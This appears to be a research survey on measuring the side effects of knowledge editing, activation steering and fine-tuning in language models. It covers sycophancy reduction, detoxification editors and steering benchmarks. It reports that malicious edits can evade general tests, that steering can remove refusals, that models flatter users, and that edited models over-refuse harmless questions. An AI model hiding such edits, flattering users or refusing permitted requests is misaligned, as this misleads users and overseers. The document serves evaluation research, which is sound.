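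Results from other 2026 papers are mixed. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier editors deteriorated significantly over 4,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes such collapses to repeated updates that distort the strongest directions in the weight matrices. Its method preserved more ability by filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), training on background stories about the new facts did better. Over five successive batches, a much milder test than thousands of separate updates, performance on earlier edits fell only modestly and MMLU scores didn't fall.

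### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first and to run every check on the unedited model as well.

1. **Perplexity on ordinary text.** This takes so little computation that a tester can repeat it after every edit or batch, and there is no point in scoring a collapsed model further. But a pass doesn't establish that the model's abilities are intact. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, 107 ordinary MEMIT edits raised Llama 2's perplexity from 37 to 100, far below their threshold of 1,000. Yet its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. A clear rise over the unedited model is therefore a better alarm than a fixed threshold.

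2. **Short prompts.** Edit prompts, rephrasings and locality prompts can reveal a failed edit or damage to nearby facts, which perplexity on general text would average away. They are also quick to score, for example with top-k overlap for locality. A pass leaves open whether the model can write a complete answer and stop.

3. **Generated answers.** The model should write without teacher forcing and stop by itself, on both edited facts and unrelated questions. This is slower and needs a judge, so a sample will usually have to do. The judge should record wrong facts, repetition and harmless rewording separately. Good answers to factual questions don't show that the model can still solve math problems or write code.

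4. **A few general tasks.** These take the most computation, so they come last. They should differ from the edits and from one another, because math can fail while encyclopedic knowledge survives. Math, code, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests would be a reasonable set. If editing continues, the tester should repeat them at intervals and retest the earliest edits. A pass applies only to the tasks tested and the number of edits made so far.

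## Turning edit tests into tests of behavior

A tester can run perplexity checks and general tasks on any changed model. Tests of rephrasings, implied facts and locality are harder to reuse because they rely on five assumptions that hold fairly well for an edit like (Louvre, located in, Rome) but mostly fail for activation steering and behavioral fine-tuning.

### Five assumptions behind edit tests

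Edit tests rely on the request to define how far the change should extend. A triple defines this for rephrasings, but not for every consequence, as the example of Rome's language showed. Steering and fine-tuning start from a set of examples, which defines the scope less clearly. If a developer collects replies that praise a poem and replies that criticize it, the two sets probably also differ in length, detail and warmth, and either method may also change those traits in the model's replies. The developer should therefore write down what should change, what should stay the same and what may do either. They should do this before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to call every change intended.

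Locality tests also assume that each off-target question has a right answer, or at least a valid reference answer from the unedited model. Many questions about behavior, such as "How do I tell my sister I can't come to her wedding?", have no single right answer, but testers can still compare replies with those of the unmodified model. They can do this by setting the steering strength to zero or by keeping a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. Because a chat model words its replies differently each time, some differences would appear without any intervention. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use several replies to each prompt, plus a second batch from the unmodified model to measure how much its replies normally vary.

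One token is enough to check whether a model places the Louvre in Rome or Paris, but short answers are inadequate for testing how steering or fine-tuning changes behavior. Flattery, for example, can take the form of an opening compliment, a remark in the third paragraph or silence about the worst flaw, and asking a model whether it flatters people reveals little about whether it does. The model has to write freely, and a person or another model has to rate the text on a separate scale for each trait. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rates flattery and agreement separately from 1 to 9, with 5 as the neutral point.

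Fact tests usually treat an edit as either made or not made, but steering has a continuous strength, $\alpha$, and fine-tuning has settings that act similarly, such as the number of training steps. Weak interventions can look precise, as constrained fine-tuning did on CounterFact+, so testers should try a range of strengths and compare methods at settings where they change the target behavior equally.

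The last assumption is that a knowledge graph can supply the related items to test. A program can follow a graph's links from Messi to Inter Miami to Major League Soccer, but no such graph links flattery to warmth, confidence or long answers. For both steering and fine-tuning, testers can instead measure a fixed set of traits after every intervention. They can only detect shifts in the traits they measure, so the set should include some with no obvious connection to the target.

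These repairs lead to a simple score. Let $s_t(y)$ be the judge's rating of reply $y$ on trait $t$, and let $y_i^{\alpha}$ be the reply to prompt $i$ at strength $\alpha$. The average change in the trait over $n$ prompts is

$$\Delta_t(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_t(y_i^{\alpha}) - s_t(y_i^{0})\right]$$

The score measures how far a trait moved. Only the specification can determine whether it should have moved.

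### Making an assistant flatter users less

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to flatter its users less. The five groups of questions used for fact edits have rough counterparts here:

| Group | Test prompt | Wanted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used for the change | "Here's my poem about autumn. What do you think?" (the poem is clumsy) | no unearned praise |
| The same behavior elsewhere | "I spent a year on this business plan. Thoughts?" (the plan has no source of income) | no unearned praise |
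| Behavior that follows | "Please grade my essay out of 10." (the essay is weak) | a lower grade, if the old one was inflated |
| Related behavior that should stay | "Is my proof any good?" (it is correct and elegant) | praise, as before |
| Distant behavior | "What is 15% of 240?" | as before |

The prompt "I think 91 is prime. Am I right?" doesn't clearly belong to any group. The claim is false, since 91 is 7 times 13. If the assistant used to agree and now disagrees, the change could be a success or a side effect.

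Researchers disagree about how closely these behaviors belong together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats flattering the user, echoing the user's false claims, and agreeing with true claims as three separate behaviors. It tests agreement only on questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance doesn't count as sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses an anti-sycophancy instruction to make the model both withhold "unearned validation" and keep its position under social pressure. A developer who built a steering vector from replies to that instruction would target both behaviors, perhaps unintentionally.

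Two specifications would settle the matter in different ways:

- **Praise only.** The assistant should stop praising work that doesn't deserve it. It should accept and reject the same claims as before.
- **Praise and false agreement.** The assistant should also stop accepting claims that it would reject if asked neutrally. It should still accept true claims.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show the percentage of replies in which a judge found each behavior, before the change and after applying it at two strengths.

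| Behavior (invented figures) | Before | Mild | Strong | Praise only | Praise and false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned praise for poems | 70 | 30 | 5 | should fall | should fall |
| Unearned praise for other work | 60 | 35 | 10 | should fall | should fall |
| Inflated grades | 50 | 30 | 10 | should fall | should fall |
| Praise for good work | 90 | 85 | 40 | should stay | should stay |
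| Disagreement with false claims | 50 | 60 | 80 | should stay | should rise |
| Disagreement with true claims | 5 | 6 | 30 | should stay | should stay |
| Correct arithmetic | 98 | 98 | 97 | should stay | should stay |

If half the claims in the test are true, the assistant's overall disagreement rate doubles from 27.5% to 55% at the strong setting. Under the praise-only specification, the whole increase is a side effect. Under the broader one, the 30-point rise in disagreement with false claims is a success, and the 25-point rise in disagreement with true claims is damage. The overall rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

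The strong setting also removes more than half of the deserved praise, so the mild one is better under either specification unless the developer cares about little other than reducing unearned praise. The mild setting still raises disagreement with false claims by 10 points. To decide whether that increase is acceptable under the praise-only specification, the developer would have to state in advance how much change is tolerable.

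Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. The fall in deserved praise from 90% to 85% could mean that 5 replies out of 100 lost their praise, or that 15 lost it and 10 gained it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests how users' opinions affect a model's answers, avoids this problem by counting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. It also separates cases where the user's opinion was correct from those where it was not.

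In real models, less deference to users often comes with more stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared two Claude models. Opus 5 adopted a position 21% of the time when the user endorsed it and 27% of the time when a source described as reliable did. Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was also less willing to change its answer when it should have. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off within single models. Training and run-time interventions that reduced yielding to unsupported pressure often also reduced justified changes of mind, and the two behaviors relied on overlapping parts of the network.

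This side effect is easy to test for. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and added a hesitant suggestion of the right answer. Models trained with its method accepted the suggestion 64.8% to 79.6% of the time, depending on the model. The developer in the flattery example could run the same test before and after the change.

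### General exams as a locality test

Several research groups have applied fact-editing methods to behavior. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, represent ethical choices as triples, with a scenario as the subject and an action as the object. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project with teammates can either credit the others or exaggerate their own part, and an edit switches the model from one choice to the other. The formal goal is the same as for fact edits, including no change outside the chosen scenario.

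ROME and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, were highly effective at changing the chosen response. A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on many other moral questions. Huang and colleagues present this broad shift as a capability of the method, but it is a locality failure under their own formal goal. The shift may still be welcome when an edit toward honesty in one scenario makes the model more honest in others. Unlike their formula, a written specification could allow for that.

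They measured side effects with four general tests, covering yes-or-no questions, factual questions, school math and whether one sentence follows from another. On Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on each test changed by at most 1.2 points, and they concluded that side effects were minimal. They also point out that a malicious edit could therefore be hard to detect. This is good evidence against using such tests to measure locality for behavior, because scores barely changed after edits of a kind that changed moral answers broadly.

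Another problem is that their moral accuracy score assumes a right answer even in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The test set labels refusal as the good action, although people disagree about this. Comparing the model's choices before and after the edit would still show whether the edit had changed them, without anyone having to decide which choice is right.

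*CounterMoral* copies the format of CounterFact more closely, with an action in place of the subject and a moral judgment in place of the object. One edit changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". The test treats the new judgment as a replacement for the old one, the way a new location for the Louvre would replace the old location. But a confession can demonstrate both, so a model could reasonably accept the new judgment and keep the old one.

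The same four general tests are also used in work on users' preferences. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapted a test in which a user with a peanut allergy asks for restaurants in Thailand. The edit links "restaurants" to "peanut-free". Scores on the general tests again barely changed, but none of those tests would show whether the model now mentions peanuts when someone asks how to open a restaurant.

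### Editing a personality through the word "I"

*Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced *PersonalityEdit*, the first test set for changing a model's personality by editing, and found the results of existing methods unsatisfactory. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) used a trait classifier to score edits toward one personality while the prompt asked for a conflicting one. Success varied widely across six pairs of traits.

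Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, had more success by treating a personality as a set of facts about the model. They used questions from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people along four pairs of traits. For example, one question asks whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive, and an edit with "I" as its subject changes the model's answer from the emotional option to the factual one. Twelve such edits, made with a corrected version of ROME, shifted the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B from Feeling toward Thinking. Its score for expressing Thinking in everyday conversations, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.365 to 0.620, compared with 0.610 for fine-tuning on thousands of labeled examples.

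The broad effect is probably related to the Louvre leak, since "I" appears in almost every conversation. Such a leak is a fault in an edit about a museum but useful when the goal is to change behavior everywhere.

To check for side effects, Hwang and colleagues measured how natural and coherent the replies were and how the model scored on a programming test. Most edits changed these little, but the edit for Perceiving, a trait associated with spontaneity, lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. The programming test was a weak check because the unedited model solved only 14% of the problems, so its score could not fall much.

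None of these measures would detect whether a model became less outgoing as it became more analytical. The judge that scores Thinking could also score the other three pairs of traits after the same edit, which would turn the questionnaire into a small battery of tests.

In one of their examples, a user mentions having had a good day at work and relaxing in front of the television. The model edited toward Thinking begins its reply with "You have an interesting perspective." This compliment doesn't fit what the user said, and it would count against the model if the developer also wanted less flattery. Scores for the target trait and for fluent writing would not reflect the problem.

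### Safe replies that are useless

Refusing harmful requests seems easier to specify. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, which are designed to trick a model into answering. Their editor, DINM, needs only one example. It finds the layer where the model's hidden states differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply, then trains part of that layer so that the model gives the safe one. A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's reply to an ordinary request.

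SafeEdit tests generalization with the harmful question alone, with a new attack prompt, with a new harmful question, and with both a new attack prompt and a new question. A classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe. SafeEdit measures locality by the fluency of replies to harmful prompts, accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the quality of news summaries.

| After one DINM edit | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
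|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to new harmful inputs | 43.5 → 86.7 | 47.3 → 96.8 |
| Fluency | 6.7 → 5.3 | 5.3 → 4.6 |
| Trivia | 55.2 → 53.4 | 51.2 → 47.5 |
| Summaries | 22.3 → 20.2 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

An edit against offensive content also made the model safer on questions about physical harm. This is a success, because the purpose was to stop harmful replies in general. If a fact edit changed answers on another subject, the change would count as a side effect.

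Wang and colleagues call the loss of general ability relatively minor, but they also found that edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. A trivia test marks such a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model forgot the city or treated the question as dangerous. Users would also run into unnecessary refusals in many requests unrelated to trivia. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) confirmed that DINM made Llama 3 8B reject reasonable requests, and noted that the usual evaluation still judged such outputs safe.

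Nonsense can also get a good safety score. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DINM on six models and found that unsafe replies largely disappeared but severe repetition was common. The classifier counts a reply that only repeats the word "Car" as safe. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe replies and more repetition, so testing an editor at a single setting can make it look better than it is.

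A better test would count a reply to a harmful request as a success only if it is both safe and coherent, and would report results at several steering strengths. It would also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and count refusals separately from mistakes.

### A limit on average damage

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, approached locality differently. They trained models on one simple example of each good or bad behavior, then tested them on more natural sentences. Instead of choosing only particular questions that should stay the same, they limited how much worse the model could become at predicting ordinary text. With $p_0$ for the original model, $p$ for the changed one and $G$ for a general collection of text, the requirement is

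$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in G}[-\log p(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \in G}[-\log p_0(x)]} \le 1+\varepsilon$$

The main comparison of training methods used $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so the average prediction loss could rise by no more than 0.01%. This makes the methods easier to compare, because each does as much as it can within the same limit.

They also set a separate threshold for success on each task. For stereotypes, the model had to give a word such as "coldhearted" a probability below 0.1% in a sentence about researchers. For gender bias, the probabilities of "he" and "she" had to be within a factor of 1.5 after a sentence that mentioned a nurse without indicating the nurse's gender. Thresholds like these suit behavior better than a single right answer, but a model can pass the stereotype test simply because it predicts words poorly. The smallest models did very well on both tasks before any training.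 Hewitt and colleagues infer that these models hadn't yet learned the biases, though for stereotypes, poor word prediction may be part of the reason.

The limit on average loss failed to prevent at least one side effect. In some test sentences, an earlier word such as "her" established a nurse's gender, so the model should have continued with "she". LoRA training against gender bias made models noticeably worse at this, even though they stayed within the limit. Such sentences are presumably rare in ordinary text, so even a large drop in performance on them hardly changes the average loss. Hewitt and colleagues found the problem only because they had also written test sentences close to the target behavior.

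They scored those sentences against the correct continuation rather than the original model's prediction, so that an improvement wouldn't count as damage. This makes sense for pronouns, where the context determines the right word, but it wouldn't work for the tone of a reply to a mediocre poem, where the unmodified model is often the only reference available.

### When the target behavior is itself unstable

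Even a careful specification may fail to describe what people want. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B judge business proposals as each of nine experts did. The experts had scored proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. For each expert, the researchers used AlphaEdit to edit the expert's background into the model, with or without the expert's stated criteria and reasoning.

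AlphaEdit with background alone raised exact agreement with the experts' scores from 17.9% to 27.9%. Adding the stated criteria lowered agreement for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that criteria written after the scoring may be rationalizations. AlphaEdit may also be bad at turning written rules into behavior, so the result doesn't show that a specification is useless to a human tester. The result suggests checking a specification against examples that people have already judged.

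The experts weren't fully consistent either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The reported percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so this figure is very uncertain. Every changed score moved by one point, whereas the edited model was off by two points or more 41.6% of the time. The experts' inconsistency therefore explains only part of the model's error.

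The study's scores measure agreement with the target expert, but nothing comparable to locality. Lin and colleagues chose AlphaEdit partly because its design limits side effects on unrelated knowledge, but a model that learned one expert's strictness about business plans might also become stricter about poems or school essays. One could test for this by having the edited and unedited models grade other kinds of work. The judges should score some replies twice, because a shift smaller than the inconsistency in their scores would be hard to attribute to the edit.

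## Measuring the side effects of activation steering

The unsteered model is always available as a baseline for activation steering, so the harder part is choosing what to compare. Early tests used factual questions, while recent ones rate the model's open-ended writing on dozens of behaviors.

### Questions about facts

Turner and colleagues tested a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings. Adding it at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. To look for side effects, they ran the model with and without the vector on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences from ConceptNet, each with a word to predict. They measured how often the expected word was among the model's $K$ most likely tokens, and the vector made almost no difference at any $K$.

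That result covers little of what steering might disturb, because it comes from one vector and most of the sentences presumably have nothing to do with weddings. The side effects were easier to see in longer text. When Turner and colleagues steered two newer models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, the text became 1.5 to 3 times less fluent, as measured by another model's perplexity. They did not examine the effect on reasoning.

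Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested facts much closer to the target. They asked whether an intervention on a model's activations can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and leave its other attributes alone. The intervention copies part of a hidden state from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the part of the hidden state at "Tokyo" that is thought to hold the continent.
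2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite the same part of the state at "Paris". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Repeat the swap with "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

For a target attribute $A$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right]$$

where Cause is the share of questions about $A$ whose answer switches to the other entity's, and Iso is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. Cause corresponds to an edit's efficacy, and Iso to its locality on other facts about the same subject.

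On Llama 2 7B, with entities not seen in training, copying the whole hidden state scored 40.5%. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts, ideally with one meaning each, scored 48.6%. The best method, which trained for Cause and Iso together, scored 60.1%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score 50%, with zero Cause and perfect Iso. A harmonic mean, which CounterFact uses for its combined score, would give that intervention zero.

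All five supervised methods did poorly at changing a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues liken these linked changes to the ripple effects that Cohen and colleagues described. But RAVEL counts a changed language as a failure, whereas Cohen and colleagues expected Rome's language to change along with its country. A model that moved Paris to Japan but kept it in Europe would get full marks on RAVEL. This scoring makes sense for finding out where a model represents each attribute, but not for judging whether a change had the right consequences.

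### Steering one behavior and rating 67

Ong and colleagues measured side effects on behavior much more broadly, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their procedure has six steps:

1. List 67 behaviors, such as showing empathy, asking clarifying questions and making the smallest possible change to a piece of code. Build a steering vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts.
2. Keep only the vectors that reliably move their own behavior in the intended direction. This left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. The remaining behaviors can still turn up as side effects.
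3. Find the range of strengths over which each vector leaves the text readable. The text's perplexity under the unsteered model may rise by at most 20%, and the text may not repeat itself too much.
4. Generate four replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths. The prompts include ambiguous requests, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because refusal, for instance, can't appear unless a prompt gives a reason to refuse.
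5. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, rate every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
6. For each prompt and each pair of behaviors, fit a straight line to the ratings as the strength rises, then average the slopes over the prompts.

With $s(\alpha)$ for the rating at strength $\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$ for the average strength, the slope for one prompt is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

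where the sums run over all the replies. Suppose that at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, a vector for thoroughness gives average ratings for humor of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.9. (These numbers are invented.) The slope is $0.044/0.004 = 11$. Multiplying by the width of the range, 0.08, gives a total change of 0.88 points.

Fitting a line uses data from every steering strength, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. But a line misses effects where steering in either direction changes a trait the same way. If humor fell whether thoroughness went up or down, the slope could be zero. Ong and colleagues found only slight curvature.

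With so many pairs, some will look related by chance. On Gemma-3-4B, there are 52 vectors with 66 other behaviors each, or 3,432 pairs. Even if steering had no side effects, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 170 of them. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the flagged pairs.

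They also steered with random directions to check whether any push on the activations would shift the ratings. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points. The typical significant side effect was about 30 times as large, though this control used only six test cells and one random seed.

### Common side effects with a common pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change on Gemma-3-4B occurred when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also raised its initiative (how often it volunteers suggestions) by 1.09 points.

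In these models, a single pattern explains about 64% of this variance. It would explain all of it if every vector had the same side effects and differed only in how strongly, and in which direction, it produced them. The pattern ranges from short, minimal answers to answers in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations step by step.

Ong and colleagues tested whether the judge simply gives longer replies higher ratings. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variance, and after they corrected the ratings for length, one pattern still explained 71% to 76%. The pattern doesn't come from overlapping definitions of the behaviors either, because the leading pattern in ratings of text from the unsteered models explained only 9% to 10%.

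This means that many side effects are not specific to the behavior being steered. If a vector against flattery also makes replies shorter and less helpful with examples, it may have moved the model along the same line as dozens of other vectors. But about half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside this pattern, including much of the effect on safety behaviors such as refusal in the two Gemma models.

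The judge is the weakest part of the study. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviors met the team's standard of 0.70 agreement. The finding that side effects are widespread doesn't depend on any one rating, but the individual entries for subtle behaviors are less trustworthy.

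### Why similar vectors don't predict side effects

Measuring every pair took about 128,000 replies per model. Comparing steering vectors by cosine similarity is a common shortcut, but it fails because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often depend on which behavior the developer steers. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Nearly all of these reversals held up when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

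No similarity score can capture such a reversal. Let $M_{ij}$ be the effect of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$, and let $f$ be any measure of similarity between their vectors. Similarity is symmetric, so

$$f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$$

and a prediction that uses $f$ alone must be the same for $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$. If one is positive and the other negative, at least one prediction has the wrong sign. Gradient similarity between facts, which Qin and colleagues used to predict the spread of edits, has the same limitation.

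Most pairs of behaviors with effects in both directions agree in sign, but a symmetric score also can't represent effects that are significant in only one direction. The counts for Gemma-3-4B imply that these make up more than half of the significant effects between steerable behaviors. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviors held out of the fit. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but Ong and colleagues chose it for each model after seeing the results.

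The failure matters most for safety, where developers sometimes check that a new vector has low similarity to the refusal vector and take this as a sign that it won't weaken refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Their own forecast treats the steered behavior and the affected one differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies, from which it learns two things. The first is a linear map $W$ that predicts a later layer's hidden state from the state at the layer where steering happens. The second is a probe $r_j$ for each behavior, a direction in the later layer that predicts the judge's rating. The forecast is

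$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

$W$ carries the steering vector forward through the model, and the inner product with the probe estimates how much behavior $j$ will rise or fall. Swapping the two behaviors gives $\langle W v_j, r_i \rangle$, which can have a different sign. The method can also cover behaviors that no steering vector works for, because they still have a probe.

Ong and colleagues flagged the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. The predicted sign was correct for 68% to 78% of these pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

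This is useful, but the advantage over cosine similarity is smaller than it seems. Cosine similarity had the right sign for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference from the new method was too small to rule out chance on any of the models. The new method was clearly better at ranking the full list of side effects for a new vector, where its correlation with the measured ranking was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity.

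The forecast is also weak at finding the largest side effects. The tenth of effects it ranked highest included only about a fifth of the largest ones. A much simpler rule did better. It predicts that a vector will most affect the behaviors that other vectors affect most. Of the five behaviors this rule ranked highest for a vector, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. However, the rule requires measurements from other vectors, and it doesn't predict how a particular vector will change a behavior.

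### From one strength to a curve

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with other ways of changing behavior on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that a model should work into its answers. A judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relating to the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose each method's best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the last result, finding that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA when labeled examples guide the choice of features.

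The harmonic mean penalizes a vector that ruins the text while adding the concept, but it can't distinguish a weak effect from a side effect. An answer that fully includes the concept but drifts off topic might be rated 2 for the concept, 1 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.5. An on-topic answer that includes the concept only faintly gets the same score if its ratings are 1, 2 and 2.

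*Does Steering Break Your Model?* measures side effects separately from success on the target. Its test suite, SteerScope, runs each adjustable method at a range of strengths and plots side effects against success. It compares 23 methods, including baselines, on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the target concept and eleven measure side effects. The side-effect metrics include relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, math, social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three metrics measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

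To draw one curve per method, SteerScope averages the eleven side effects. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on metric $j$ at strength $\alpha$, with higher scores being better, and $R_j$ is the metric's full range, the composite side effect is

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{R_j}$$

A value of 0.10 means the metrics fell by an average of 10% of their ranges. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the concept rating on the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite value of 0.12.

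Side effects generally grew with success on the target. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger composite side effects. Methods that train their intervention generally did better than those that compute a vector directly from activations, the approach Ong and colleagues used.

Despite this result, a steering method can have a stronger effect than prompting with more side effects, or a weaker effect with fewer. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points on a set of English prompts, compared with 0.96 for prompting. On the larger model, A-PSR lost this advantage. It raised the rating by 1.41 points, while a plain instruction to include the concept raised it by 1.45, though the instruction also pulled answers off topic more than A-PSR did.

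Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so the study also tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of cases with weights drawn uniformly, no method beat prompting on both counts. When a few metrics received most of the weight, this was still true in 89% of cases on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A developer who cares mainly about one kind of damage should therefore look at that metric directly. For example, methods that did little harm on most metrics did not necessarily do well on false refusals.

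Relevance, one of the eleven metrics, partly conflicts with the target. The prompting baseline includes an instruction to mention the concept even if it seems out of context, and an answer about taxes that successfully brings in the Golden Gate Bridge will seem less relevant. For this kind of target, the developer has therefore asked for some loss of relevance.

### Gains and losses that cancel

SteerScope's average has another weakness, which is that improvements offset damage. If steering raised one score by 0.2 and lowered another by 0.2, the two would cancel. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, square the changes first. With $y_d$ for the score on dataset $d$, and $n$ datasets outside the target, they define entanglement as

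$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

In the same example, $E$ is 0.2. But it would also be 0.2 if both scores had improved, so it measures the amount of change rather than the amount of harm. Reporting each change separately, with its sign, avoids both problems.

Researchers steered three models with five methods to reduce bias, reduce false statements, or remove refusals of harmful requests. They measured the effects on 18 datasets in nine areas of safety. Every method caused substantial entanglement, meaning changes in behaviors it did not target. Social behaviors, which include flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation, worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%.

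Steering against false statements also changed political views, from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left, depending on the model. Political views have no correct answer to score against, so Siu and colleagues report only the change from the unsteered model. That is enough to show that a vector meant to affect accuracy had a side effect.

### The same vector in another language

SteerScope also tests whether steering vectors work on prompts unlike those used to build them. It applies vectors built from English examples, at the strength that worked best in English, to the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It compares each steered result with the unsteered model's result in the same language, so that a small model's ordinary weakness in Korean, for example, doesn't count as a side effect.

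These results are for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. Each cell gives the English figure, then the average for the other four languages. DiffMean computes its vector the way Ong and colleagues did, while HyperSteer and FLAS train a network that produces the intervention from a description of the concept.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
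| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

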